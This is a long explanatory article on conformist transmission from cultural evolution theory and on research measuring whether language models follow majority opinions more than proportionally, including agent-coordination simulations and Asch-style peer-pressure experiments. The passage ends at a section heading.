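# Conformist transmission and majority-following in language models

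## What conformist transmission is

Conformist transmission is a form of social learning in which a learner adopts the most common view in a group at a rate higher than that view's share of the group. The term comes from cultural evolution theory, in which anthropologists and biologists build mathematical models of how beliefs and habits spread. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the idea its standard form in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and researchers have since looked for it in people, monkeys, birds and fruit flies. Language models are a newer candidate. These computer programs learn from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive, and much of the text they learn from records what people think. The older theory supplies the baseline needed to tell whether such a program leans towards the majority, and by how much.

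Social learning is learning from others instead of from one's own trial and error. *Conformity in mate choice*, an article on animal and human culture, defines it to include learning from the products of others' activity, so reading counts. A learner's demonstrators are the people or animals whose views it can observe and copy. The simplest learner copies one demonstrator at random, so if 60 per cent of them hold a view, it adopts that view with a probability of 60 per cent. This is proportional copying, or unbiased transmission, and apart from chance it leaves the share of each view unchanged. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, contrast it with conformist transmission, under which a behaviour at 60 per cent might rise to 65 per cent in a generation.

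A conformist learner adopts the majority view with a probability greater than the share of the group that holds it. Under anticonformity, the probability is lower than that share.

Everyday usage and much of psychology define conformity more loosely. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* points out that a person who adopts a view held by 60 per cent of people 60 per cent of the time would probably count as conforming by the traditional definitions of social psychology. Here, that person is only a proportional copier. In *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* (2014), Claidière, Bowler and colleagues renamed the strict kind "hyper-conformity" to distinguish the two. Majority-following is a convenient name for the broad kind, meaning any tendency to adopt a view more often the more common it is. An adoption curve plots the probability of adopting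 a view against the share of demonstrators who hold it. Majority-following is any rising line on this graph, and proportional copying is the straight diagonal. Conformist transmission is an S-shaped curve that lies below the diagonal when the view is in the minority and above it when the view is in the majority.

### The model with three demonstrators

Boyd and Richerson's model shows where the S shape comes from. Suppose a share p of a large population holds view A and everyone else holds view B. Each learner meets three randomly chosen demonstrators, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. If all three agree, the learner adopts their view. If they split two to one, a learner who copied views in proportion to their frequency among the demonstrators would adopt the majority view with probability 2/3. The model adds D/3 to that probability and subtracts the same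 amount from the minority view's 1/3, so D measures the strength of conformity.

| Demonstrators holding A | How often this sample comes up | The same at p = 0.6 | Probability of adopting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 0.216 | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 0.432 | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 0.288 | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0.064 | 0 |

The share of A in the next generation, p′, is the sum over the rows of how often each sample comes up times the probability of adopting A. *Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, takes the same route. The terms without D add up to p³ + 2p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)², which is p multiplied by the square of p + (1 − p), in other words just p. The terms with D are D[p²(1 − p) − p(1 − p)²]. Taking out the common factor p(1 − p) leaves

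p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

When D = 0, copying is proportional and the share p stays the same. At p = 0.6, the product p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so half-strength conformity (D = 0.5) raises the share from 0.6 to 0.624. When D = 1, the learner always sides with the majority of its three demonstrators, and the share rises to 0.648.

That last figure is not higher, even though the learner always follows the majority, because about 35 per cent of random threesomes from a population split 60 to 40 contain a majority for the less common view. Larger samples mislead less often, so the same rule gives 0.683 with five demonstrators. The extra pull also varies with p. It peaks at a share of about 0.79, where even full conformity adds less than ten percentage points in one step. It vanishes at unanimity and at an even split, so an experiment that tests only near-even splits could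 easily miss it.

But these small steps add up over generations. Starting from 0.6, A passes 99 per cent in six generations at D = 1 and in twelve at D = 0.5. The population stays unchanged only at p = 0, p = 0.5 and p = 1, and the middle point is unstable, so even a slight imbalance grows. Proportional copying does not push the population towards either end, which is why theorists insist on distinguishing it from conformist transmission, even though the difference can seem trivial for a single learner.

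Negative values of D give anticonformity, which pushes the population back to an even split. At the extreme, D = −2, the learner always takes the view of the odd one out. Milder values are easy to mistake for conformity. A learner with D = −0.2 still sides with two demonstrators against one 60 per cent of the time, and its adoption curve still rises. *Conformists and mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2008) concludes that experimenters can separate conformity from weak nonconformity only by comparing the adoption curve with the diagonal, because larger majorities attract more followers in both cases.

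Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extend the model to any number of options. With three demonstrators, the share pᵢ of option i becomes pᵢ + D pᵢ(pᵢ − S), where S is the sum of the squares of all the shares, and a learner whose three demonstrators all disagree picks one of them at random. S is also the chance that two people drawn at random agree, so under conformity an option spreads when its share is larger than that chance, even if that share is below half. With three options at 40, 35 and 25 per cent, S is 0.345, and one step of full conformity (D = 1) raises the most common option to 42.2 per cent and lowers the least common to 22.6. The second option rises slightly at first and declines later. In the long run, the option that was most common at the start takes over, and options that tie for first place share the population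 equally.

The strength of conformity can also vary, since with four or more demonstrators the model allows a different coefficient for each mix of views. Denton and colleagues cite fruit flies that copied the majority's choice of mate more than proportionally when 60 per cent of the females they watched agreed, but less than proportionally when 83 per cent did. When opinions lie on a scale, "the majority" may have no obvious meaning. If half a population sits at each extreme, the average lies in the middle, where nobody is. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, define conformity in such cases as a preference for clusters of common positions, and find that under many conditions this fits data on human decisions better than averaging does.

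### When following the majority pays

Conformity is useful when the majority is more likely to be right than a demonstrator picked at random. If three demonstrators form their views independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of holding the better view, the majority holds it 64.8 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority holds it only 35.2 per cent of the time. According to Efferson and colleagues, conformity exaggerates any existing bias, good or bad.

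Something else must therefore move the population towards the better view first. In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, individual learning does this. The population is split into several subgroups, each living in one of two environments that reward different behaviours. In every generation, individuals copy a behaviour, then try to work out for themselves which behaviour is better, and keep the copied one if the evidence is unclear. Some migrate, and those with the wrong behaviour for their environment are less likely to survive. Genes set both how much an individual relies on copying and how conformist the copying is. Nearly everyone starts out relying only on individual learning, and the simulation runs for 300,000 generations.

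Strong conformity evolved over most of the range tested. D, the strength of conformity, settled just below its maximum of 1 when the environment had a 2 to 20 per cent chance of switching in each generation, and it stayed above 0.8 until that chance reached about 40 per cent. Conformity was weaker when individual learning was barely better than chance, because the majority's behaviour then carried little information. It was also weaker when individual learning was almost perfect. Strong conformity evolved only when there was a little migration. Without newcomers, most members of a subgroup already behave correctly, so copying a random member works nearly as well as copying the majority.

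These simulations were partly meant to answer an objection to the earlier theory from the anthropologist John Tooby. He argued that the newly useful behaviour is rare just after the environment changes, so conformists would keep to the old one. This did put conformists at a disadvantage in the simulations, but it seldom outweighed the benefits of conformity. As the environment became less stable, copying fell from 67 per cent of learning to 20 per cent, and the individuals who learned for themselves could make the new behaviour common. Those who still copied did better by copying the majority.

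Henrich and Boyd also use conformity to explain why neighbouring groups stay different. If 5 per cent of each group's members take their beliefs from the other group and everyone copies beliefs in proportion to how common they are, the difference between the groups shrinks by a tenth each generation, since each side moves 5 per cent of the way towards the other. Conformity can stop this, because beliefs from the other group start out in the minority and so become rarer. However, *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* reports cases with migration in which conformity does not preserve the difference.

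Natural selection did not shape language models, so the evolutionary argument is no reason to expect conformity in them. The arithmetic about majorities holds for any learner, but its weak point is that it requires demonstrators who are better than chance.

### What people do

The best-known experiments on conformity are poor evidence for conformist transmission. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after a group of confederates had all given the same wrong answer. According to the summary in *The illusion of conformity* (Dubois, 2026), people judging alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, while over a third of participants went along with the group. This is strong social influence, but when fifteen of the sixteen people in a room give the wrong answer, a conformist in the strict sense would have to give it more than 94 per cent of the time.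 Efferson and colleagues plotted Asch's figures and found that all of them fell outside the region that conformity allows. They do not conclude that his subjects were nonconformists, because the subjects could see the lines and were influenced by what they saw as well as by the group.

Their own experiment separated the two. Seventy students in Zürich chose repeatedly between two "technologies", one of which paid more on average. Some of them, the individual learners, learned from their own payoffs. The others saw no payoffs, only how many of five individual learners had picked each option. On average this second group showed a conformist bias, but individuals varied a great deal and some did not conform.

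Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, returned to the line-judging task, without deception. Their 74 participants saw between two and six lines for three seconds, picked the longest, watched the real choices of the others in their group, and then answered again for money. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's choices and classed anyone with a steep enough curve as conformist. By that test, 97 per cent were conformists. In a second experiment with only two lines, 85 per cent were conformists, or 91 per cent after a correction for random answers that the researchers had mixed in with the real ones. No participants were anticonformist.

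A response to majorities can be steep without being more than proportional. When participants in the first experiment chose between two lines and saw 80 per cent of the others agree on one, the fitted curve gives a 59 per cent chance of switching to it, well below the 80 per cent that proportional copying would give. Even for a unanimous group, the curve gives only about 85 per cent. With six lines, 80 per cent agreement made a switch practically certain. The researchers' explanation is that people come with a view of their own, which a majority has to outweigh, and that agreement is more informative when there are more options. Support of 35 per cent is below chance for one of two options but more than twice chance for one of six. Two earlier studies had found no conformist bias, but they did not pay for right answers. The human evidence therefore supports a steep response to majorities,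 but whether that response is more than proportional depends on the number of options and on how much people already think they know.

### Why a uniform group proves little

Agreement within a group doesn't show that its members have a conformist habit, because other processes can also produce it. In any finite group, even proportional copying ends in uniformity, because each view's share changes at random and a view that dies out has nobody left to copy it from. Groups can also converge without copying. Dubois simulated animals that adjusted how much they explored by trial and error alone, while predators tended to pick out the odd one. Across 972 combinations of conditions, an average of 95 per cent of the groups converged on a single level of exploration. *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* (Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling, 2017) shows that a population can move towards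 its majority even when each learner observes one individual at a time and so never sees a majority.

In *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) defend an earlier warning that the S-shaped curve can also mislead when researchers draw it from data on a whole population, although it looks like better evidence because the theory predicts it. In their simulations, two other rules produced the same curve. Under the first, individuals copy at random, but only from a small fixed set of leaders. If four of five leaders hold view A, everyone who copies a leader has an 80% chance of adopting A. When only 60% of the whole group holds A, this looks like a more than proportional response to the group. Under the second rule, individuals prefer one view and copy it more readily when they meet it.

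Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, traced the second result to the setup of the simulations. Every run began at an even split, and the curve pooled runs in which everyone preferred A with runs in which everyone preferred B. The pooled curve was S-shaped, although neither set of runs produced an S on its own. Acerbi and colleagues accept this diagnosis but reply that real experiments pool their groups as well. Acerbi and colleagues had also suggested that a well-known curve from wild great tits could have arisen without conformity, but they withdrew that inference in *Author Correction* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2019). Smaldino and colleagues seem right that the leader rule produces a convincing S only in special cases. A narrower warning still applies, which is that a curve from population data is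 evidence of conformity once researchers have ruled out favoured leaders and favoured views.

The cleaner method is to control exactly what a single learner sees and vary the share of demonstrators on each side. Swapping the two views also helps, because otherwise a preference for one view could be mistaken for a response to the number of demonstrators. This is much easier to do with software than with birds.

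### Where a language model meets other people's views

A language model has demonstrators in two places: its training data, which is the text it learned from, and its context, which is the text that a user or another program supplies before the model answers. If one opinion appears a million times in the training data and its rival appears a thousand times, they are loosely a majority and a minority, though nobody has an exact count. A context can hold a poll result, a thread of comments, or the replies of other AI systems, and an experimenter can set exactly how many demonstrators take each side. The model's stance is the position it then states or chooses, on a factual question or any other.

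A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so measuring its stance takes some care. At each step, the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, a hundred sampled answers will contain about sixty yeses, and the share of yeses estimates the probability of adoption in the three-demonstrator model.

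Instead of choosing a word at random according to the probabilities, software can also take the most probable word every time. The same model then answers "yes" a hundred times out of a hundred. A model whose probabilities exactly match the shares in its context is a proportional copier under random sampling, but it looks like an extreme conformist when the software always takes the most probable word.

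## Whether models follow a majority more than proportionally

The most detailed adoption curves for language models come from an experiment in which the choice itself did not matter. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) simulated groups of AI agents, each a language model that receives a short prompt and replies with a choice. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

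### Two meaningless options

All the agents in a group run on the same model. The opinions are only letters, usually k and z, and half the agents start with each. At each step, the researchers' program picks one agent at random and gives it a list of all the others, each with a random name and its current opinion. In the prompt, the researchers call the others "your friends" and ask which opinion the agent wants to support, without telling it to agree. The agent has no memory, and its own current opinion is not on the list. Its reply becomes its new opinion.

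The researchers used letters because the models strongly preferred "yes" when the options were "yes" and "no". The models still slightly prefer some letters, so the program also swaps the two labels at random between steps, which makes a preference for k help each side equally often. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo describes the setup as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". The majority is therefore no more likely to be right than anyone else, so the usual argument for following it doesn't apply. The design also avoids the problem described in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, because each data point is one model's reply to a list whose contents the experimenter knows.

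The researchers describe the state of a group by m, the share of agents for the first opinion minus the share against it. An even split gives m = 0, a 60 to 40 split gives 0.2 and unanimity gives 1 or −1. They found that the probability of choosing the first opinion roughly follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The fitted number β, the majority force, sets how steep the S is. At β = 0 the model is equally likely to choose either opinion, and at very large values it always chooses the majority opinion. The odds of choosing the first opinion are e raised to the power 2βm. In a group of 50 with β = 2, each agent who switches to the first opinion raises those odds by about 17 per cent.

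The study covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from June 2024, so all ten are now more than two years old. In groups of 50, the GPT-4 models, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus had clearly S-shaped curves, while Claude 3 Haiku's was flatter. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula at all. It tended to go against small majorities, which is a strong form of anticonformity.

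These differences determined whether whole groups reached unanimity. Groups of agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus did so in all 20 runs, within an average of ten updates per agent. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and those running on Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time.

De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that every model obeyed the same mathematical law. That claim is too strong for the preprint's data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is not the only exception. Two of the researchers' five rewordings of the prompt gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the formula described badly. One rewording did the same to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though less severely. GPT-4 Turbo's curve hardly changed.

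### Why large groups fail to agree

Physicists use the same formula for the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. De Marzo and colleagues used the model's results to predict when a group will agree. A group settles where its members' choices reproduce the existing split, which happens when m = tanh(βm). If β is below 1, the only such point is an even split, and opinion fluctuates around it. If β is above 1, the even split is unstable and one opinion gains a majority, but a few agents may keep choosing the other. The group reaches full agreement quickly only when β exceeds a second threshold, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size N.

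At that second threshold, a settled group has about one dissenter on average, and an ordinary random fluctuation can remove that last dissenter. This is because the share of dissenters is about e raised to the power −2β when β is fairly large, which equals 1/N at the threshold. In a group of 50, the threshold is just under 2. With β = 1.5, the same group would settle with three or four dissenters, and all of them would have to change sides at about the same time for the group to become unanimous. The expected wait for this grows exponentially with the size of the group.

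For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, while the threshold for agreement rose. Beyond the group size where the two meet, agreement becomes practically unattainable. The researchers estimated this critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In another simulation, 150 Llama agents faced a series of decisions, and the group split whenever its members disagreed. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one of the lasting groups had 25 members.

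Critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. The researchers compare critical size with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain at most about 200 personal relationships. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, says that AI has a Dunbar number too. I would not put much weight on the comparison, because nobody gave people this task.

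*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the decline of β with group size. The study used nine newer models and 100 pairs of mostly political opinions, and fitted a second number, h, for a model's own leaning. When group size was varied from 20 to 500 for three models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed level or rose slightly. The newer models may handle long lists better, but the opinions and the prompt also changed, so the cause is unclear. A critical size would exist even with a constant β, because the threshold keeps rising with N. It would be about 55 agents for β = 2 and about 400 for β = 3.

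### The strict test

These results do not yet show whether the models are conformist in the strict sense. The study does not compare its curves with proportional copying, but its formula makes the comparison possible. If p is the share of agents who hold the first opinion, then m = 2p − 1. Substituting this into the formula and differentiating with respect to p shows that the curve's slope at an even split is β. Proportional copying has a slope of 1 everywhere, so β above 1 means conformist transmission around an even split, and β between 0 and 1 means that the model follows the majority less than proportionally.

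With a 60 per cent majority, m = 0.2. A model with β = 2 then adopts the majority's view with probability ½[tanh(0.4) + 1], or about 0.69. This is well above 0.6, so the model is conformist. A model with β = 0.5 adopts the majority's view with probability of about 0.55. It is not conformist, because it follows the majority less than proportionally.

Conformity under this formula also has an upper limit. Even when everyone else agrees, a model with β = 2 adopts their view only 98.2 per cent of the time, whereas a proportional copier would always adopt it. The model therefore follows very large majorities less than proportionally. This begins at a majority of about 98 per cent for β = 2 and about 75 per cent for β = 1.1.

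The critical value of 1 that the researchers took from physics is also the boundary between conformist and less than proportional copying. In their equations, the group's average opinion, m, changes at a rate of tanh(βm) − m, which is twice the gap between the probability of adopting a view and the share of agents who already hold it, so a group moves away from an even split only if its members adopt the majority view more than proportionally.

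At the critical size, β equals the threshold, so we can calculate β from each critical size. The last two columns below are calculated this way and are only as exact as the estimated sizes.

| Model | Critical group size | β at that size | Chance of adopting the view of a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | 80% |
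| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | over 3.5 at 1,000 agents | over 80% |

All four models pass the strict test at these sizes, some by a wide margin. In Boyd and Richerson's model, a learner who always sides with the majority of three random demonstrators has a slope of 1.5 at an even split, and with five demonstrators the slope is about 1.9. Llama 3 70B's slope falls between the two. GPT-4 Turbo's curve is about as steep as it would be if the model always followed the majority of 17 to 19 agents drawn at random from the thousand.

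However, whether a model follows the majority more than proportionally can depend on the size of the group. The researchers gradually enlarged the groups and stopped testing a model once its β was clearly below 1. Such a model follows the majority more than proportionally among a few dozen agents and less than proportionally among several hundred. A low β need not mean that the model resists the majority, because random answers and swapping the labels also flatten the curve. If a model still prefers k, swapping the labels averages two S-curves that lean in opposite directions, and the average is less steep in the middle. The reported values are therefore more likely to understate the response to the majority than to overstate it.

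For the newer models, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues report the share of opinion pairs for which a group could get trapped in a position its members individually lean against. The share was more than 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Their theory allows this only when β is above 1, so at least that share of each model's pairs should have a β above 1. In each of three model families, the larger version usually had a higher β than the smaller one, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

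### The power form and sampling temperature

Research on animals often uses a different S-shaped curve, which raises the odds to a power:

P/(1 − P) = [p/(1 − p)]ᵃ.

If 60 per cent of demonstrators hold a view, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Raising those odds to an exponent, a, of 2 gives 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 69 per cent of adopting the view. An exponent of 1 gives proportional copying. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020) uses a version of this rule to study how new behaviour spreads through animal networks, and infers conformity only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent lies above 1. The slope at an even split equals a, so a and β are directly comparable there.

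| Share holding the view | Formula with β = 0.5 | Formula with β = 2 | Power form with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.0% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| 80% | 64.6% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 69.0% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 72.7% | 98.1% | 99.99% |
| 100% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

The last two columns are almost identical for small majorities and differ by less than two percentage points at unanimity, but that difference has a large effect on a group. Under the power form, nobody adopts a view that has no supporters, and any exponent above 1 eventually makes the leading opinion unanimous. No dissenters would then remain to produce a critical size of the kind described above. The prediction depends on how often a model picks an option that almost nobody holds, which is hard to measure because, at a rate of 1.8 per cent, 200 answers would contain only about four such choices.

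The power form also describes sampling from a model at temperature T, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The sampling software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a proportional copier sampled at temperature T follows the power form with a = 1/T. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the likelier option approaches 1.

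De Marzo and colleagues ran their simulations at T = 0.2, which could have undermined the whole study. At that setting a = 5, so a model whose own probabilities were exactly proportional would choose the view of a 60 per cent majority 88 per cent of the time and would appear more conformist than GPT-4 Turbo.

The researchers' checks at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 answer the objection fairly well. If sampling produced all the randomness, a model with β = 3.75 at T = 0.2 would have β = 0.75 at T = 1 and fail the strict test, but they saw no substantial difference between the curves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues likewise found little change between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 in two newer models. One explanation is that a model is almost certain of its answer to any particular list, so temperature has little effect, and its answers vary because the names, order and labels change from list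 to list.

The rule a = 1/T holds when the answer is a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. It fails when the model reasons first, because the software applies the temperature to every token of the reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from raising the probability of the whole text to a power, because it sharpens the probabilities at each step without regard to what might follow. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two methods coincide on the final token.

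Suppose a model can take three lines of reasoning. One has a 40 per cent probability and leads to answer A, while the other two have 30 per cent each and lead to B. At T = 1, B wins 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 favours the most likely single line of reasoning, which leads to A, so B's share falls to 32 per cent. Under the rule, it would rise to 88 per cent. Both studies by De Marzo's group asked for a bare answer, and the second turned the newer models' reasoning off or down to a minimum, so their curves may not apply to models that reason before answering.

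### When the model has already answered

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash yes-or-no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. The prompt told the model that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No", and what percentages of its ten peers had given the same answer and the opposite one. They varied the level of disagreement in steps of ten percentage points and repeated each combination at least 30 times, at a temperature of 1.

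Again, the probability of changing the answer followed an S-shaped curve, but the curve was shifted. A proportional copier would change its answer half the time when half of its peers disagreed. On green energy, Gemini reached that rate only when between 55 and 95 per cent of its peers disagreed, depending on the question and the starting answer. When asked what it valued, for instance, it changed an assigned "Yes" half the time only when 85 per cent of its peers were against it. At that point it was copying far less than proportionally, although its curve was steep. Participants in the line-judging experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues showed the same pattern when they had only two lines to choose from.

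Gemini usually kept whichever answer the prompt had assigned to it when its peers were evenly split. This assigned answer probably accounts for much of the shift, because De Marzo's agents did not see their own previous opinion. Some of the rest may come from the wording. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that questions about attitudes were the hardest to move from "No" to "Yes", and they relate this to negativity bias in people. But two of the three attitude questions asked whether the model had a positive feeling *because of* morality or financial benefits, and these needed 95 per cent disagreement to move. The third asked only whether it felt positively about the benefits for the nation, and needed 72 per cent. A model could reject the stated reason, or the idea that it has feelings, without having a general negativity bias.

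When the researchers repeated the green energy test with GPT-4o-mini, using only the economic questions, the model typically changed its answer half the time at 40 to 50 per cent disagreement. They interpret this as a response to a dissenting minority. The result is also close to proportional copying at that point, since a proportional copier would change its answer 45 per cent of the time at 45 per cent disagreement. The strict test also requires the slope of the response curve, which cannot be determined from this threshold alone.

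### Whether the agents only complete a list

De Marzo's agents may be continuing a pattern in the text rather than responding to other agents. Language models continue text, so a prompt full of k's and z's could lead them to produce k or z in similar proportions. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) illustrate this effect in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave several open models a sequence of coin flips in words and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" for the next flip. The models began with a bias towards heads and moved towards the frequencies in the sequence as it grew longer. Three flips made a marked difference, but even a hundred did not remove the bias completely.

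The researchers compare this with Bayesian updating, in which a prior expectation counts as a number of imaginary flips added to the real ones. The predicted chance of heads then rises in a straight line with the share of heads in the list. If the prior is worth ten flips, the slope is 50/60, or 0.83, for a list of 50 flips and 0.98 for a list of 500. Gupta and colleagues also found that recent flips counted for more than older ones, but in a shuffled list this effect averages out and the line stays straight.

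List completion of this kind therefore predicts a slope that stays below 1 and rises towards it as the list gets longer. The more capable models in De Marzo's study had slopes well above 1, and for most models the slope fell with longer lists. A low temperature could steepen a list-completer's curve, but the models' curves barely changed at a temperature of 1. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results also count against list completion, because their prompt gave percentages instead of a list. However, the coin-flip models are smaller than most of those in De Marzo's study, and further training may have made the larger models' answers more extreme, so list completion with a steeper curve remains possible.

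As a control, De Marzo and colleagues gave the models a sequence of k's and z's and asked for the most frequent letter, with no mention of friends or opinions. When the share of k's could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, all ten models were right at least 94 per cent of the time. When it lay between 40 and 60 per cent, GPT-3.5 Turbo found the majority in 80 per cent of sequences of 501 letters, and GPT-4 Turbo in 75 per cent. The control used a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo than the main experiment. Longer sequences did not cause the steady decline that larger groups had caused.

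The researchers conclude that their results come from the social nature of the prompt. The control shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo could identify a majority that it did not follow, so poor counting does not explain its low majority force. But the two prompts differ in their instructions as well as their social content, since one asks for the most frequent letter and the other for the opinion the agent wants to support. The control therefore doesn't show that the stronger models followed the majority because the list described other agents. A cleaner control would keep the free choice and remove the friends, leaving only repeated letters. This would test whether repetition alone could explain the results, a possibility that *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) raises for tests of peer pressure.

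## How a model's own belief limits the pull of a majority

The agents in De Marzo's simulations had no reason to prefer k to z, so they could base their choices only on what the other agents chose. On most questions, a model already leans towards an answer because of its training. If it leans towards "Canberra" as the capital of Australia and ten people in its context answer "Sydney", their answers have to outweigh that leaning. Psychologists set up this kind of conflict in people seventy years ago, and researchers have since adapted their design to language models.

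### From Asch's lines to invented participants

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes Asch's line-matching experiment, in which each student sat with six to eight others who were secretly working with him. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer aloud.

The 123 students made mistakes in 36.8 per cent of these rounds, although about a quarter of them never gave in. The error rate rose from 3.6 per cent with one opponent to 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three. Adding more opponents made little difference, with rates of 37.1 per cent for seven and 31.2 per cent for fifteen. Asch also tried to make the majority so obviously wrong that nobody would follow it, but some students gave in even when the lines differed by seven inches. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error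 rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid participants for right answers.

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked small open models from four families a series of questions, then repeated each question with invented answers from other "participants" in the context. On factual topics, they kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly alone. Models switched to the participants' wrong answer more often as the number of participants grew. The longer prompt alone does not explain this effect, because adding more participants made little difference to Llama 3 8B when they gave random answers instead of agreeing.

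Zhu and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, so their test doesn't show how much the probabilities changed. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 95 per cent when the model is alone and 51 per cent after the participants have spoken. The model's answer stays the same, so the test records no conformity. If the probability drops to 49 per cent instead, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 51 per cent, the test records a complete reversal.

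### The missing-word experiment

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking a few questions many times. They tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026, at a temperature of 1. The questions were ten sentences, each with a missing word, in the style of an American college admissions test. In one, Anna had studied for weeks but "couldn't shake the feeling of" ____ when she saw trigonometry problems in her exam.

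Each model first filled each blank 100 times. Any word that made up at least 5 per cent of its answers counted as preferred. Another model then supplied three words that the tested model had never written. One meant nearly the same as the tested model's most frequent word, one shared part of its meaning, and one meant something very different. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 usually wrote "dread" for Anna's feeling, and the three unused words were "apprehension", "unease" and "excitement".

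The model then answered multiple-choice questions, each offering a pair of these words and two fillers with distant meanings. It answered every question 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants. The participants all chose the word in the pair that the model had chosen less often when alone. The options appeared in random order, with the same set of orders in every condition.

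With ten participants, the models chose another of their own preferred words 49 percentage points more often than they had alone. For unused words, the average shift was 30 points when the meaning was near, 24 when it was fairly near and zero when it was distant. The models chose fillers in only 583 of nearly 198,000 answers, so the invented answers pulled them towards one particular word rather than just making them more erratic.

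A single participant shifted answers towards a preferred word by 22 points. The average shift increased until there were five participants and changed by less than three points between five and ten, much as Asch's error rate levelled off after three opponents. All six models conformed, and with ten participants their shifts towards preferred words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

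Some odd cases are not visible in the averages. GPT-6 Sol never chose "indiscriminate" over "wanton" destruction when alone. It did so 64 per cent of the time after two participants had, but only 29 per cent of the time after ten. When alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 called a gallery "deserted" rather than "empty" in 43 per cent of its answers, but it did so in only 2 per cent after five or ten participants had chosen "deserted". Perhaps a long run of identical answers looks like a trick, but the experiment did not test this.

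Switching to the majority's answer also didn't make the models' answers worse, because "anxiety" describes Anna's feeling about as well as "dread". The results therefore show how far a majority can move a choice between acceptable answers, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can make a model abandon a correct factual answer.

### Belief and evidence in odds

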